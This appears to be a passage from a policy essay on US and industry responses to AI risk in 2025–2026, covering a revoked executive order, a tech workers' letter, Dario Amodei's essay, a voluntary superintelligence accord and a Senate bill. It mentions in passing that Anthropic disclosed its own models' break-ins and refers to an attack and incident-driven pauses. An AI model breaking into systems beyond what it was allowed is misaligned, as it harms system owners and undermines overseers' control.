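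President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, although the warnings about AI had not changed. The following month, Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. A Chinese company, DeepSeek, had just surprised American investors with a cheap and capable model. In July, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

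American voters had not asked for this change. According to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plan opposed regulation on the grounds that regulation would stop the United States from dominating AI. Majorities in both parties were open to the argument that rules might harm innovation, but still favoured all five of the survey's proposals for regulating AI. The change of president and competition with China explain the policy much better than public opinion does. Even a comparison that frightened most voters might therefore have had little effect on the White House.

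### Pacing, brakes and guardrails

The campaign for limits revived in the summer of 2026. The technology workers who wrote to Washington in July called their letter "Pacing the Frontier". The title still suggests a race, but one run at an agreed speed, which matched the joint slowdown they wanted. The Hugging Face attack happened the same month. The letter shows that many people in the industry were worried, but politicians received it and the news of the attack at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

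Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew attention partly because it cost him money. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. His accusation of gambling was vivid, but many people had said similar things without making the news. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The resignation alone is unlikely to have prompted the essay, because Amodei had already signed the July letter and Anthropic had already disclosed its own models' break-ins.

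Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. The incidents had made executives willing to promise something, but Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Commercial rivalry explains that choice well, because a company can let evaluators in without falling far behind its competitors, but it can't slow down alone without risking its lead.

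Within days, Axios reported that President Trump had dismissed guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing competition with China. The fire comparison does not address that reason. Someone who believes that China will build the same technology anyway can agree that it is dangerous and still want the United States to build it first.

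On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. Incidents probably helped prompt him to sign, since OpenAI's latest pause had begun only days earlier. Rivalry and the companies' own interests better explain why the accord has no legal force.

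The AI accord takes its remedies from corporate accounting, not from fire safety or nuclear treaties. It relies on auditors, internal controls and board committees, which large companies use to oversee their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud, Congress strengthened such requirements and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts. The accord has no such penalties. No campaign had compared AI to corporate accounting, which suggests that officials and executives often use the tools they know, whatever comparison is in the news.

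Bernie Sanders repeated the comparison with fire on 2 December, when he quoted Bengio in the Senate. The companies had paused voluntarily, but Congress had not yet imposed the pause Sanders wanted. Part of his bill follows from his comparison with restaurant inspections. Health inspectors who close a restaurant let it reopen once it meets the rules, and the bill would similarly halt advanced systems other than superintelligence until safety regulations are in place. But inspectors don't ban restaurants, so his proposal to ban superintelligence needs the separate argument that some failures would be irreparable. To become law, the bill would need Republican votes in the Senate and either President Trump's consent or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
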